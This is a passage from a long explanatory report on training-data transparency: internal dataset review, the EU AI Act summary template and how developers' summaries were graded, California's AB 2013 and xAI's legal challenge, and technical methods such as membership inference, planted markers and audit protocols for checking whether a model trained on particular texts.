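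Part of the framework still works in these conditions, because a team can test an existing dataset against new requirements. A developer who downloads an abandoned dataset can write a specification and a testing report for it, and take responsibility for the decision to use it. Somebody else has to keep the data available and correct. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest long-lived university repositories such as Harvard's Dataverse, while Yoo and colleagues want researchers to share the work through a common platform. Neither proposal gives the curator control over copies, a problem that BigScience's contracts address.

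Another objection is that paperwork may replace judgement. Google's own teams copied answers from one Data Card to another, and they could copy a requirements specification just as easily. The framework offers some protection because someone has to test the actual data against the requirements, and the adversarial tester has to look for problems the requirements miss. That protection depends on the reviewer having the power to stop a release, and it is weaker for requirements that are hard to measure. Some curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed doubted that fairness can be measured at all, so a dataset could pass every test without anyone knowing whether it is fair.

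The most serious problem is that affected people have no power in an internal review. The reviewer, the auditor and the maintainer may all work for the organisation that wants to publish the dataset. Ana can speak at a consultation or file an objection, but the framework gives her no vote and no appeal. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that information is necessary but not sufficient for accountability, and they support holding public hearings and involving randomly chosen citizens.

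Defenders of internal review can reply that insiders see confidential documents and can stop a mistake before it happens, whereas Ana usually finds out afterwards. Egele and colleagues propose an ethics committee that includes people representative of those in the data and at least one member from outside the organisation, and whose members have no conflicts of interest. This would be an improvement if the committee could block a dataset. If it can only advise, the university can record Ana's objection and still publish her call.

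## Laws that make developers disclose their training data

The European Union and California now have laws that require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but not to list the works they used. Most of the dispute over both laws is about how much detail a summary needs.

### What the EU requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what they trained it on. This includes developers who release their models under open-source licences, although the Act exempts them from some other duties.

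The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a template that developers have to fill in. The Commission published it in July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. It doesn't have to cover pages that a finished model looks up to answer a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

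The template has three parts. In the first, developers identify themselves and the model and describe the training data as a whole, including its size, languages, types of content and latest collection date. In the second, they list the data's sources. In the third, they explain how they respected opt-outs and what they did to remove illegal content.

The list of sources is the longest part, and the detail required depends on where the data came from:

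- Public datasets: the developer must name and link to each "large" one and describe the rest in general terms. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or audio.
- Licensed data: the developer must say whether it has licensed any from rights holders or their representatives, and of what type, but not from whom.
- Other private datasets: the developer must name the main ones if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describe them generally.
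- Crawled websites: the developer must name its crawlers, explain how they behave, give the dates of collection, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- User data: the developer must say whether it trained on people's conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and describe those products.
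- Synthetic data: the developer must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and describe any other models that did, including its own unreleased ones.
- Anything else, such as books the developer scanned or answers it paid people to write: a short description is enough.

These thresholds leave out many datasets. At most 33 datasets of one type can each exceed 3% of the total, because 34 would add up to more than 100%. A developer who trained a speech model on 1,000 public datasets of equal size, including HarbourTalk, would not have to name any of them.

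The list of domains has a similar gap. Suppose a developer crawls 200,000 websites, and Ana's forum ranks 30,000th by amount of text. The list can stop at 20,000, so it can leave out the forum. If the developer got the forum's pages from Common Crawl instead, it wouldn't have to list the forum, however large, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

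### What the template leaves out

The Commission says it balanced the public's interest against the protection of trade secrets. Developers don't have to disclose individual works or the exact mixture of sources, and they can give the size of their data in broad ranges. For text, the ranges are less than one billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The filtered Common Pile and Danish Dynaword would both fall in the middle range, although one is almost 100 times the size of the other.

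The Commission requires developers to disclose little about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the licences. That makes sense for a newspaper that sold its archive, but less so for Ana. If her forum licensed its members' posts to a developer, as Reddit's user agreement allows Reddit to do, the public summary might show only that the developer had licensed some text.

Someone who modifies another company's model enough to become its legal provider only has to describe the data they added. They must also name the original model and link to its public summary if there is one. A reader may have to follow several links, and the chain can end at an older model that has no public summary yet. Developers who keep training a model on new data must update its public summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

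The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces it, could act on it only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps if they can't recover the information without disproportionate effort, but they must identify and justify them.

The AI Office can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether a particular work was in the training data.

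### Grading the public summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade developers' public summaries of their training content. It breaks the template for these summaries into small pieces and defines 242 metrics, each of which checks one thing, such as whether the developer gave contact details. An evaluator scores each metric as sufficient (1), partially sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0).

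The scores determine two percentages. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score measures whether people can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives more important metrics more weight, on a scale from 1 to 25. If a section had only two metrics, weighted 25 and 1, a developer who satisfied only the first would score 96%.

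In January 2026, after an extensive search, the researchers found only four documents that developers had labelled as public summaries. These covered Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss model Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and an image generator from Bria. The researchers found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although many major developers had released updated models since the duty began. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond.

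The researchers also graded a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, because it resembled the template. Microsoft answered a question about public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Vague answers like this make a datasheet useless. The document scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. However, Microsoft hadn't called it a public summary, and one isn't due until August 2027 because Phi-4 came out before August 2025.

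Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Bielik's developers scored 88% for transparency but only 71% for usefulness. For their public datasets, they referred readers to research papers instead of putting the information in the document. Hugging Face lost points for entering the models that produced its synthetic data in the wrong field.

These scores have important limits. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and one person scored each document before another checked it. They counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who disclosed more than the minimum, so a developer could meet its legal duty and still lose points. Because they generally assumed that statements were correct unless something in the document contradicted them, a developer who lied clearly and consistently could get an A.

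A high score also doesn't always mean a reader learns much. Bria scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness, but it said it had trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

### What the largest developers have published

The number of public summaries has grown quickly. Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, had found 39 by 7 August 2026, just after enforcement began. By early December its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. The group had graded 64 of them and listed another 46 models that seemed to need a summary but didn't have one it could find.

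| Developer | Public summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
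| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |

Only ten of the 64 documents got at least a B+ for both transparency and usefulness, and none of them came from the largest developers. For usefulness, 27 of the 64 got a D+ (40 to 49%) or worse.

Part of this gap comes from differences in willingness to disclose. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative had already published their training data or detailed accounts of it, so they had nothing to gain from vague answers. Small projects also tend to have simpler data. In January, several of the template's fields on crawling and user data didn't apply to Apertus or SmolLM3, but a company with its own crawler and millions of users has to fill in nearly everything. That would explain why the work is harder for OpenAI or Google, though both can afford to do it.

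IBM earned every available point for training data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, yet the AI Accountability Lab couldn't find a public summary for any of the four IBM models it thinks need one under EU rules. IBM may have disclosed the same facts elsewhere, but a rights holder looking for the EU summaries wouldn't find them.

The number of missing summaries is uncertain because it is unclear which models need their own. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a version of Luna, it might not need a separate summary. The researchers counted such models separately because each is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, but the AI Office may disagree.

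The specific defects that the researchers reported in August are more serious than the grades alone suggest:

- Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but not which versions. Anyone can look up a site in a particular crawl, so with this information Ana could have checked whether her forum's pages were available to the developer.
- No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires the top domains.
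- Some developers, including Mistral, hadn't named their crawlers, so site operators couldn't learn from the documents which names to block.
- Some wording was too vague to rely on. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, which doesn't tell the reader whether it did.
- Google described whole families of models in one document, even where it had trained them differently. Anthropic and Mistral published separate documents for each model, and these often showed important differences.

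The documents were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its public summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, and the researchers found several other companies' pages almost by accident. Under the Commission's notice, the summaries should be clearly visible on the developer's website and available wherever the developer distributes the model.

The template may cause some of these problems. Blankvoort and colleagues found that developers filled in its free-text fields in very different ways, which made the answers hard to compare. They suggest a more structured template. But the free-text fields don't explain a missing list of domains, because the template specifies what to list and even suggests attaching the list as a file.

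Small developers seem more willing to discuss their mistakes. Of the four projects the researchers contacted in January, only the Apertus team had replied by the time they wrote their paper. The team accepted the criticisms and planned to take them into account next time. Its next public summary, for Apertus 1.5, got a B+ for transparency, down from an A.

Chinese developers have started to comply too. In August the researchers found a public summary from only one, MiniMax. By December they had found documents from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek as well, though most of the grades were C or lower. This suggests that the law can at least get companies outside Europe and America to publish something.

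The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied. The lab mentions no fines so far. The AI Office's response to the missing domain lists will matter most, since accepting public summaries without them would make one of the template's clearest requirements optional.

### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 became law in September 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, whether free or paid. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including open models and systems from small companies. It exempts only systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

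Developers must post a "high-level summary" on their websites covering 12 topics. The table compares eight of these with the EU's requirements.

| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets and top crawled domains | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensing | Whether the developer licensed any data, and of what type | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
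| Copyright | How the developer respected opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material or is all in the public domain |
| Personal information | Whether the developer trained on its users' data | Whether the data includes personal information |
| Aggregate consumer information | No separate question | Whether the data includes any |
| Synthetic data | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used it |
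| Purpose | No separate question | How the data serves the system's purpose |
| Cleaning | How the developer removed illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |

The other four topics are the number of data points, their types, when the developer collected them and when it first used them. Developers can give ranges or estimates for datasets that keep changing.

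AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices. California's Justice Department has requested money for enforcement. The statute doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. As of January, the attorney general had issued no guidance and taken no enforcement action, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

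OpenAI and xAI have used this freedom to describe their training data in broad groups. In its published statement, OpenAI lists the data it used across its systems, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting data around 2018. A rights holder can't learn from this whether OpenAI used a particular site, and a customer can't use it to compare two OpenAI models. xAI's statement lists groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

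### xAI's case against the law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California on 29 December 2025 and published its statement the next day. It said the statement revealed no trade secrets, but argued that full compliance would. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their own statements and didn't sue.

In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued. It made three constitutional arguments:

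- The state would be taking private property without compensation, because information about xAI's datasets is a trade secret that would lose its value once public.
- The law violates freedom of speech by forcing xAI to publish information about its models.
- The law is too vague, because it doesn't make clear which datasets it covers or how much detail developers must give.

xAI also argued that the law would do little for consumers, who care how well a model performs, while its rivals could use the information to copy its methods.

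Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he agreed that xAI had the right to sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of the three arguments.

The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but said xAI had offered too few facts about its own. The company had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, and had not claimed that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's objection to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The judge was also unconvinced that the word "dataset" is too vague, since xAI had used it throughout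 its complaint.

The argument about speech was harder to decide. American courts can apply stricter or more lenient tests to a law that compels speech. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The most lenient test gives the state much more room to require factual statements about a product.

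Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information for choosing between products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He rejected xAI's claim that no consumer could find information about training data useful. But he said there wasn't yet enough evidence to decide whether the law goes further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, which isn't enough for an injunction.

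xAI appealed. California replied in July that the information will help consumers choose between models, which the attorney general called "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarises a supporting brief from free-speech lawyers at Columbia University, argues for the lenient test. In their view, accurate information about products helps people make decisions, and the law doesn't seem to burden xAI unduly.

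The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is reasonable because the statute's 12 topics are a minimum. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The court is deciding only whether to block enforcement temporarily, so even a win for xAI wouldn't settle the constitutional questions.

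The level of scrutiny the courts apply could still affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling under strict scrutiny could endanger the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover safety at the largest AI developers. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies better grounds to sue and delay such laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief against xAI, expects the courts to favour California.

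### How much a trade secret needs protecting

xAI's objection is most convincing for sources that competitors don't know about. It says developers put substantial resources into finding good data, "particularly from sources their competitors are not using". A developer that had discovered a valuable archive of engineering manuals could lose its advantage by naming the archive, and rivals would learn whom to approach for a licence.

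The objection is much weaker for Common Crawl, which every large developer already knows. The EU template broadly follows this distinction, requiring developers to name large public datasets but usually letting them keep private ones confidential. Lists of crawled domains fall in between. Each site is public, but a list of thousands could show rivals which subjects a developer had concentrated on. The template's list would give them only a rough idea, because it covers only the top tenth of domains and doesn't show how much text came from each.

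In California, the trade-secret argument depends on how much detail the state demands. Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepts statements as general as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable. The attorney general's office has already told the appeals court that the law requires only high-level descriptions. That position helps California defend the law but makes it harder for the state to insist on details that Ana could use.

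Sokhansanj sees one stronger argument for xAI, which concerns its older models. Whether the loss of a trade secret counts as a taking depends partly on whether the owner, when developing it, could reasonably expect to keep it secret. AB 2013 was enacted in September 2024 but covers models from 2022 onward, so xAI could argue that it chose the data for its earlier models under different rules. That argument doesn't apply to models developed since the law was enacted.

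### One question at a time

Another California bill, AB 412, would go further than AB 2013. As introduced in 2025, it would require developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had trained on and to answer rights holders who asked about their own works. Opponents say that listing every work is unworkable. No register covers all copyrighted works, so a developer with billions of web pages could not look up their owners.

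This objection is strong against requiring a complete list of works and owners, but weaker against requiring developers to answer individual questions. FineWeb already records a web address for every page. A developer with similar records could search for Ana's forum in seconds and tell her whether its pages were in the data, without knowing who owned them. The search would miss copies on other sites, so a negative answer wouldn't prove that her forum's text was absent. The EU recommends, but does not require, that developers answer much the same question. Making this compulsory would help Ana more than extending the list of domains from the top 10% to the top 20%.

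Japan has relied on voluntary disclosure, and its code of August 2026 isn't binding. In the UK, the House of Lords voted several times in 2025 to make developers disclose their use of copyrighted works. The government resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act passed that year without the requirement. It instead requires ministers to report on the subject. Developers that sell worldwide will still have to publish some information about their training data, because the EU's rules apply to any general-purpose model on its market, wherever the developer is based.

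### What a list of contents can't explain

Supporters of these laws want them to improve safety as well as help copyright owners. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by the American advocacy group CAIDP, argues that removing certain material from training data is probably the best way to stop models from helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Without information about the data, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether they cleaned their data and why, but a high-level answer such as "we removed harmful content" wouldn't show whether they had removed the right material.

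Will Orr (2026) agrees in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the published statements are vague, but argues that more detailed ones still wouldn't make developers accountable. A list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why the developer included them or how anyone could challenge the choice. In Orr's account, developers build datasets through many improvised decisions, then describe the process as though it had been orderly and leave out the alternatives they rejected.

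Orr gives the example of web crawlers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, widely linked English-language sites from established institutions. A small birdwatching forum might be missing from a dataset because few sites link to it, and a complete list of domains would show that it was missing but not why.

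Some of this criticism applies to the EU template. Developers must describe their general approach if they used only part of a large public dataset, and must explain how they removed illegal content. But the Commission expressly excludes choices meant to make a model more capable, which probably have the greatest effect on what goes into the data. AB 2013 goes a little further by requiring developers to explain how their data serves the system's purpose, though one sentence about improving the model could technically meet this requirement.

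Orr's argument applies more to researchers than to rights holders. Ana can object to her forum being in the dataset without knowing why the developer chose it. But a researcher studying why a model's Danish is poor would learn more from the developer's reasons for filtering Danish pages than from a list of the pages it kept.

Requiring reasons would also raise the trade-secret problem again, since a developer's reasons for choosing its data are likely to be more valuable to a rival than the name of a public dataset. Developers could instead give sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, so that the regulator could question their choices without revealing them to competitors. Sokhansanj notes that some other laws already work this way, and SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. But Ana would have to trust the regulator to ask about her forum, and under the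 AI Act, the AI Office doesn't check whether a developer used a particular person's work.

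## Testing a developer's account of its training data

To find out whether a developer used her posts, Ana or someone acting for her would have to test the model. How much a test can establish depends mainly on the tester's access. Ana can see only the model's outputs. A researcher may also have the training data, and an auditor may have the developer's cooperation.

### Testing for one page

A language model gives every token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Training on a text usually raises these probabilities, so Ana could look for signs that a model was trained on her kingfisher post by checking whether it gives the post's tokens unusually high probabilities. Researchers call this kind of test membership inference.

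It is hard to decide what counts as an unusually high probability. Any good model will give a high probability to "the kingfisher is a small bird with bright blue feathers", whoever wrote it. The tester can compare the result with that of a reference model, a similar model whose developer didn't use the text. The tester also has to choose a threshold. A strict threshold produces fewer false positives (texts the test flags although the developer never used them) but misses more of the texts the developer did use.

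Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that researchers should judge these tests by how many training texts they identify at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. A test can have good average accuracy and still be unable to identify any single text with confidence. Most earlier tests did badly by this measure.

Many early tests for training data seemed to succeed on large language models for reasons unrelated to training. To measure false positives, researchers need texts that they know the developer didn't use, and they often chose ones written after the developer had collected its data. But a test can distinguish an article about a referendum in February 2023 from one written in 2016 by date or style alone. *SoK* (2024), a review of this research, found strong differences between the supposedly used and unused texts in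 all six datasets it examined, using a simple word-counting classifier that didn't use the model at all.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reached the same conclusion about Min-K% Prob, a popular test based on the least likely tokens in a text. When the used and unused texts came from random splits of the Pile, the test's AUC ranged from 0.4 to 0.7. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen used text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, so guessing gives 0.5.

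*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such weak results. Developers train on enormous datasets, often going through them only once, so a single text may leave little trace. Texts used in training also overlap with texts that weren't. If ten other sites quote Ana's post, a model may learn most of it without her page. Better tests have helped only a little. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports on attacks that required training many reference models, which is very expensive. They did better than guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7.

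### An experiment with a known answer

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the best current evidence in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and methods. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched on subject area, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to add to the training data. The institute's original model had trained on the same data in the same order without these documents, so it was an almost perfect reference model.

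The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which neither document had appeared in the training data before and the chosen one was then added once. Training raised the probability of each token in the chosen document by about 2% on average, relative to its partner. The chosen document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The effect was quite consistent, but too small to settle most individual cases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the basic test caught only 3.8% of the documents used in training. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%.

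Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, most accusations can be false if few of the tested pages were in the training data. The table applies the 3.8% test to 10,000 pages.

| Pages the developer used | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.2%) | About 1 | About 100 | 0.8% |
| 500 (5%) | 19 | 95 | 17% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 190 | 50 | 79% |

Some documents are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the basic test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, which tend to be short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Detection rates also rose with repetition, from 6% for papers that appeared once to 14% for those that appeared twice, 41% for four times and 79% for eight. The later figures are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs. If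 many sites had copied Ana's post, she would have a better chance of detecting it, though she couldn't tell which copy the developer had used.

These results overstate how well the method would work for outsiders, because nobody outside a company has an almost perfect reference for its model. Without any reference model, none of the tests detected more than 1.6% of the documents at the same false-positive rate.

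An accused developer could also argue that the test flagged an item only because it resembled one in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests often flag unused items that closely resemble used ones. If the developer had trained on another birdwatcher's description of the same riverbank, the test might flag Ana's even if hers was never used.

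### Testing for a whole collection

Dataset inference tests whether a developer used a body of text, such as everything on Ana's forum. It combines evidence from many pages, which can be enough even when the evidence from any one page is too weak. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership tests do work on language models, but only when the tester combines many documents.

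Suppose the forum's operator has 13 published posts and pairs each with a very similar unpublished one. The operator checks which post in each pair gains more probability under the developer's model, compared with a reference model. If the developer used none of the posts and the pairs are truly alike, the published post should win about half the time. The chance of it winning at least ten of the 13 pairs is then 378 in 8,192, or 4.6%, which is the false-positive rate if the operator accuses the developer only after ten or more wins.

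Banaei and colleagues used a similar test that also accounts for the size of each difference. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test would require 13 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a collection that had been in the training data. It would require 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the version of OLMo from just before the final stage, which anyone can download.

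The documents being tested have to be compared with documents of the same kind. Training a model on some scientific papers also raised the probability it assigned to papers the researchers had left out. When they compared 13 unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A bigger collection would not fix this, because the bias affects every comparison.

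Few site operators keep a suitable set of unpublished posts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating them with a model. However, synthetic posts might differ subtly from the published ones, and the paper warns that even subtle differences between the two sets can cause false positives.

Another obstacle is that some commercial systems return only text, without probabilities. To work with text alone, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, train two sets of their own models, one with the disputed dataset and one without, and check which set's answers are closer to the suspect model's. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) instead compares a model's completions before and after fine-tuning, using text the model never trained on to judge how large a change is normal.

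*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises the more basic objection that an outsider can't measure a test's false-positive rate. That rate is how often the test would flag a text the developer hadn't used, and an outsider can't retrain a commercial model without the text. Comparing the text with unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem, because publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model may have trained on their writing.

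They imagine that J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data, the model would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne" because of the reviews and fan pages. A test comparing the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books. This problem is serious for famous works but matters much less for Ana's forum, which few people quote. The forum's operator would still struggle to prove that the published and unpublished posts were alike.

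### Markers planted before publication

The operator can avoid most of these problems by adding something random to the pages before publishing them. Suppose they generate 1,000 random strings, choose one by lottery, hide it on every page and keep the other 999 secret. Later, they measure how probable a model finds each string and rank all 1,000. If the developer didn't train on the forum, the hidden string has no advantage over the others. Zhang and colleagues show that the chance of it ranking among the top k of N strings is then at most:

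false-positive rate ≤ k / N

The false-positive rate is at most 1% if the operator requires a place in the top ten, and 0.1% if they require first place. Calculating it requires no reference model and no knowledge of the rest of the training data. However, the lottery must be fair, and the string must be meaningless so that nobody has a reason to write about it elsewhere.

The marker also has to appear often enough for the model to learn it. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, on hashes that already appeared in its Stack Exchange data, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. In experiments with small models, marking more than about 200 documents helped little further. Markers became weaker as the training dataset grew, but stayed strong if the model grew with it.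 Ana's one post is too little to mark, but a forum with a few hundred pages might be enough.

Curators may accidentally remove a marker string hidden in a page's code when they extract the visible text. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. These replacements stay in the text, but they became harder to detect when several rights holders used the method independently.

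*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a less conspicuous marker. A language model rewrites each document several times, favouring a different secret set of words each time. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. If a suspect model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones, its developer probably trained it on them.

All these methods have to be in place before a crawler arrives, so they can't help with posts that developers have already collected. For older material, the strongest evidence from a model's outputs is usually a long, distinctive passage that the model reproduces from a short prompt. The New York Times used such passages in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. But as Wei and colleagues point out, models can't reproduce most of the texts they trained on.

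### Searching the training data

Someone with a copy of the training data can search it for Ana's post. It is harder to work out which parts of the data influenced a particular answer.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute developed OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of training tokens for the longest stretches of a model's output that appear there word for word. It then ranks the documents that contain them. To find a phrase without reading all the data, it uses a suffix array, which is a sorted index of every position in the data.

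Exact matching fails once somebody has changed the words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below the paper's own method on a measure of how high each method ranked the right source. Each new name splits a long match into short phrases that appear in many documents. The same would happen if a curator had a model rewrite Ana's paragraphs.

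Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much an item affected an answer. One method, TracInCP, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that developers save during training. For each checkpoint, it calculates two gradients, which describe how the weights would change if the developer trained the model on Ana's post and on the answer. It then multiplies them together and adds up the results:

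influence = Σ gradient(post) · gradient(answer)

The score is positive if training on the post would make the answer more probable, and negative if it would make it less probable.

An influence score can't establish whether Ana's post was in the dataset. The developer may have trained on the post without any measurable effect on what the model says about kingfishers. The formula also needs only the post and the checkpoints, so it will give a score to a post that the developer never used, and that score may be high.

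*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that many of the training examples that most influenced a model's answer didn't state the fact in it. Some had apparently only made a common name, or a certain kind of answer, more likely. If a model says that kingfishers nest in riverbanks, the influential pages might include some about the nests of other birds. Paying people for their pages' influence would therefore reward different people than paying them for supplying the facts.

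Attribution now takes less computing time. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes software that records compressed gradients while a model is being fine-tuned, instead of going through the data again afterwards. The software added 2.6% to the training time of a model with 1 billion weights, compared with 10.7% for the best existing tool. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, the figures were 11.3% and 27%.

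The accuracy of attribution scores is harder to establish, because checking them properly means retraining a model hundreds of times on different parts of the data. Nautiyal could do this only for a very small model. On a model with 160 million weights, no attribution method did clearly better than noise. Attribution was also no better than simpler techniques at finding mislabelled examples.

### Checking the training run itself

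A developer who wants others to believe its account can offer much stronger evidence. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a protocol that lets an auditor check whether a declared dataset really produced a model. It works like this:

1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a random number and hashes the result. This gives a seed, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one item would produce a different seed, so the training run is tied to that exact dataset.
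2. The developer trains the model and saves regular checkpoints.
3. The developer gives the auditor the dataset, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints.
4. The auditor checks that the last checkpoint is the released model, then recalculates the seed and checks the starting weights and data order.
5. For each stretch between two checkpoints, the auditor tests about 1% of the items that the developer says it used there.
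6. The auditor retrains any suspicious stretches, along with a few random ones, and checks that the weights come out nearly the same. They won't match exactly, because hardware introduces small variations.

The test in step 5 depends on how models memorize:

memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the item

Testers can track memorization through loss, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Memorization of a text normally jumps just after the model trains on it, then fades. If a developer claims to have trained on Ana's forum between the fifth and sixth checkpoints but didn't, the jump will be missing.

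The new checks require 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining. In the main experiment, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights was trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, with 18 stretches between checkpoints. Retraining one stretch would add about 5.6% of the original computing. The researchers also found the memorization pattern in published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger models. They have not shown that the whole protocol works on a model as large as today's largest.

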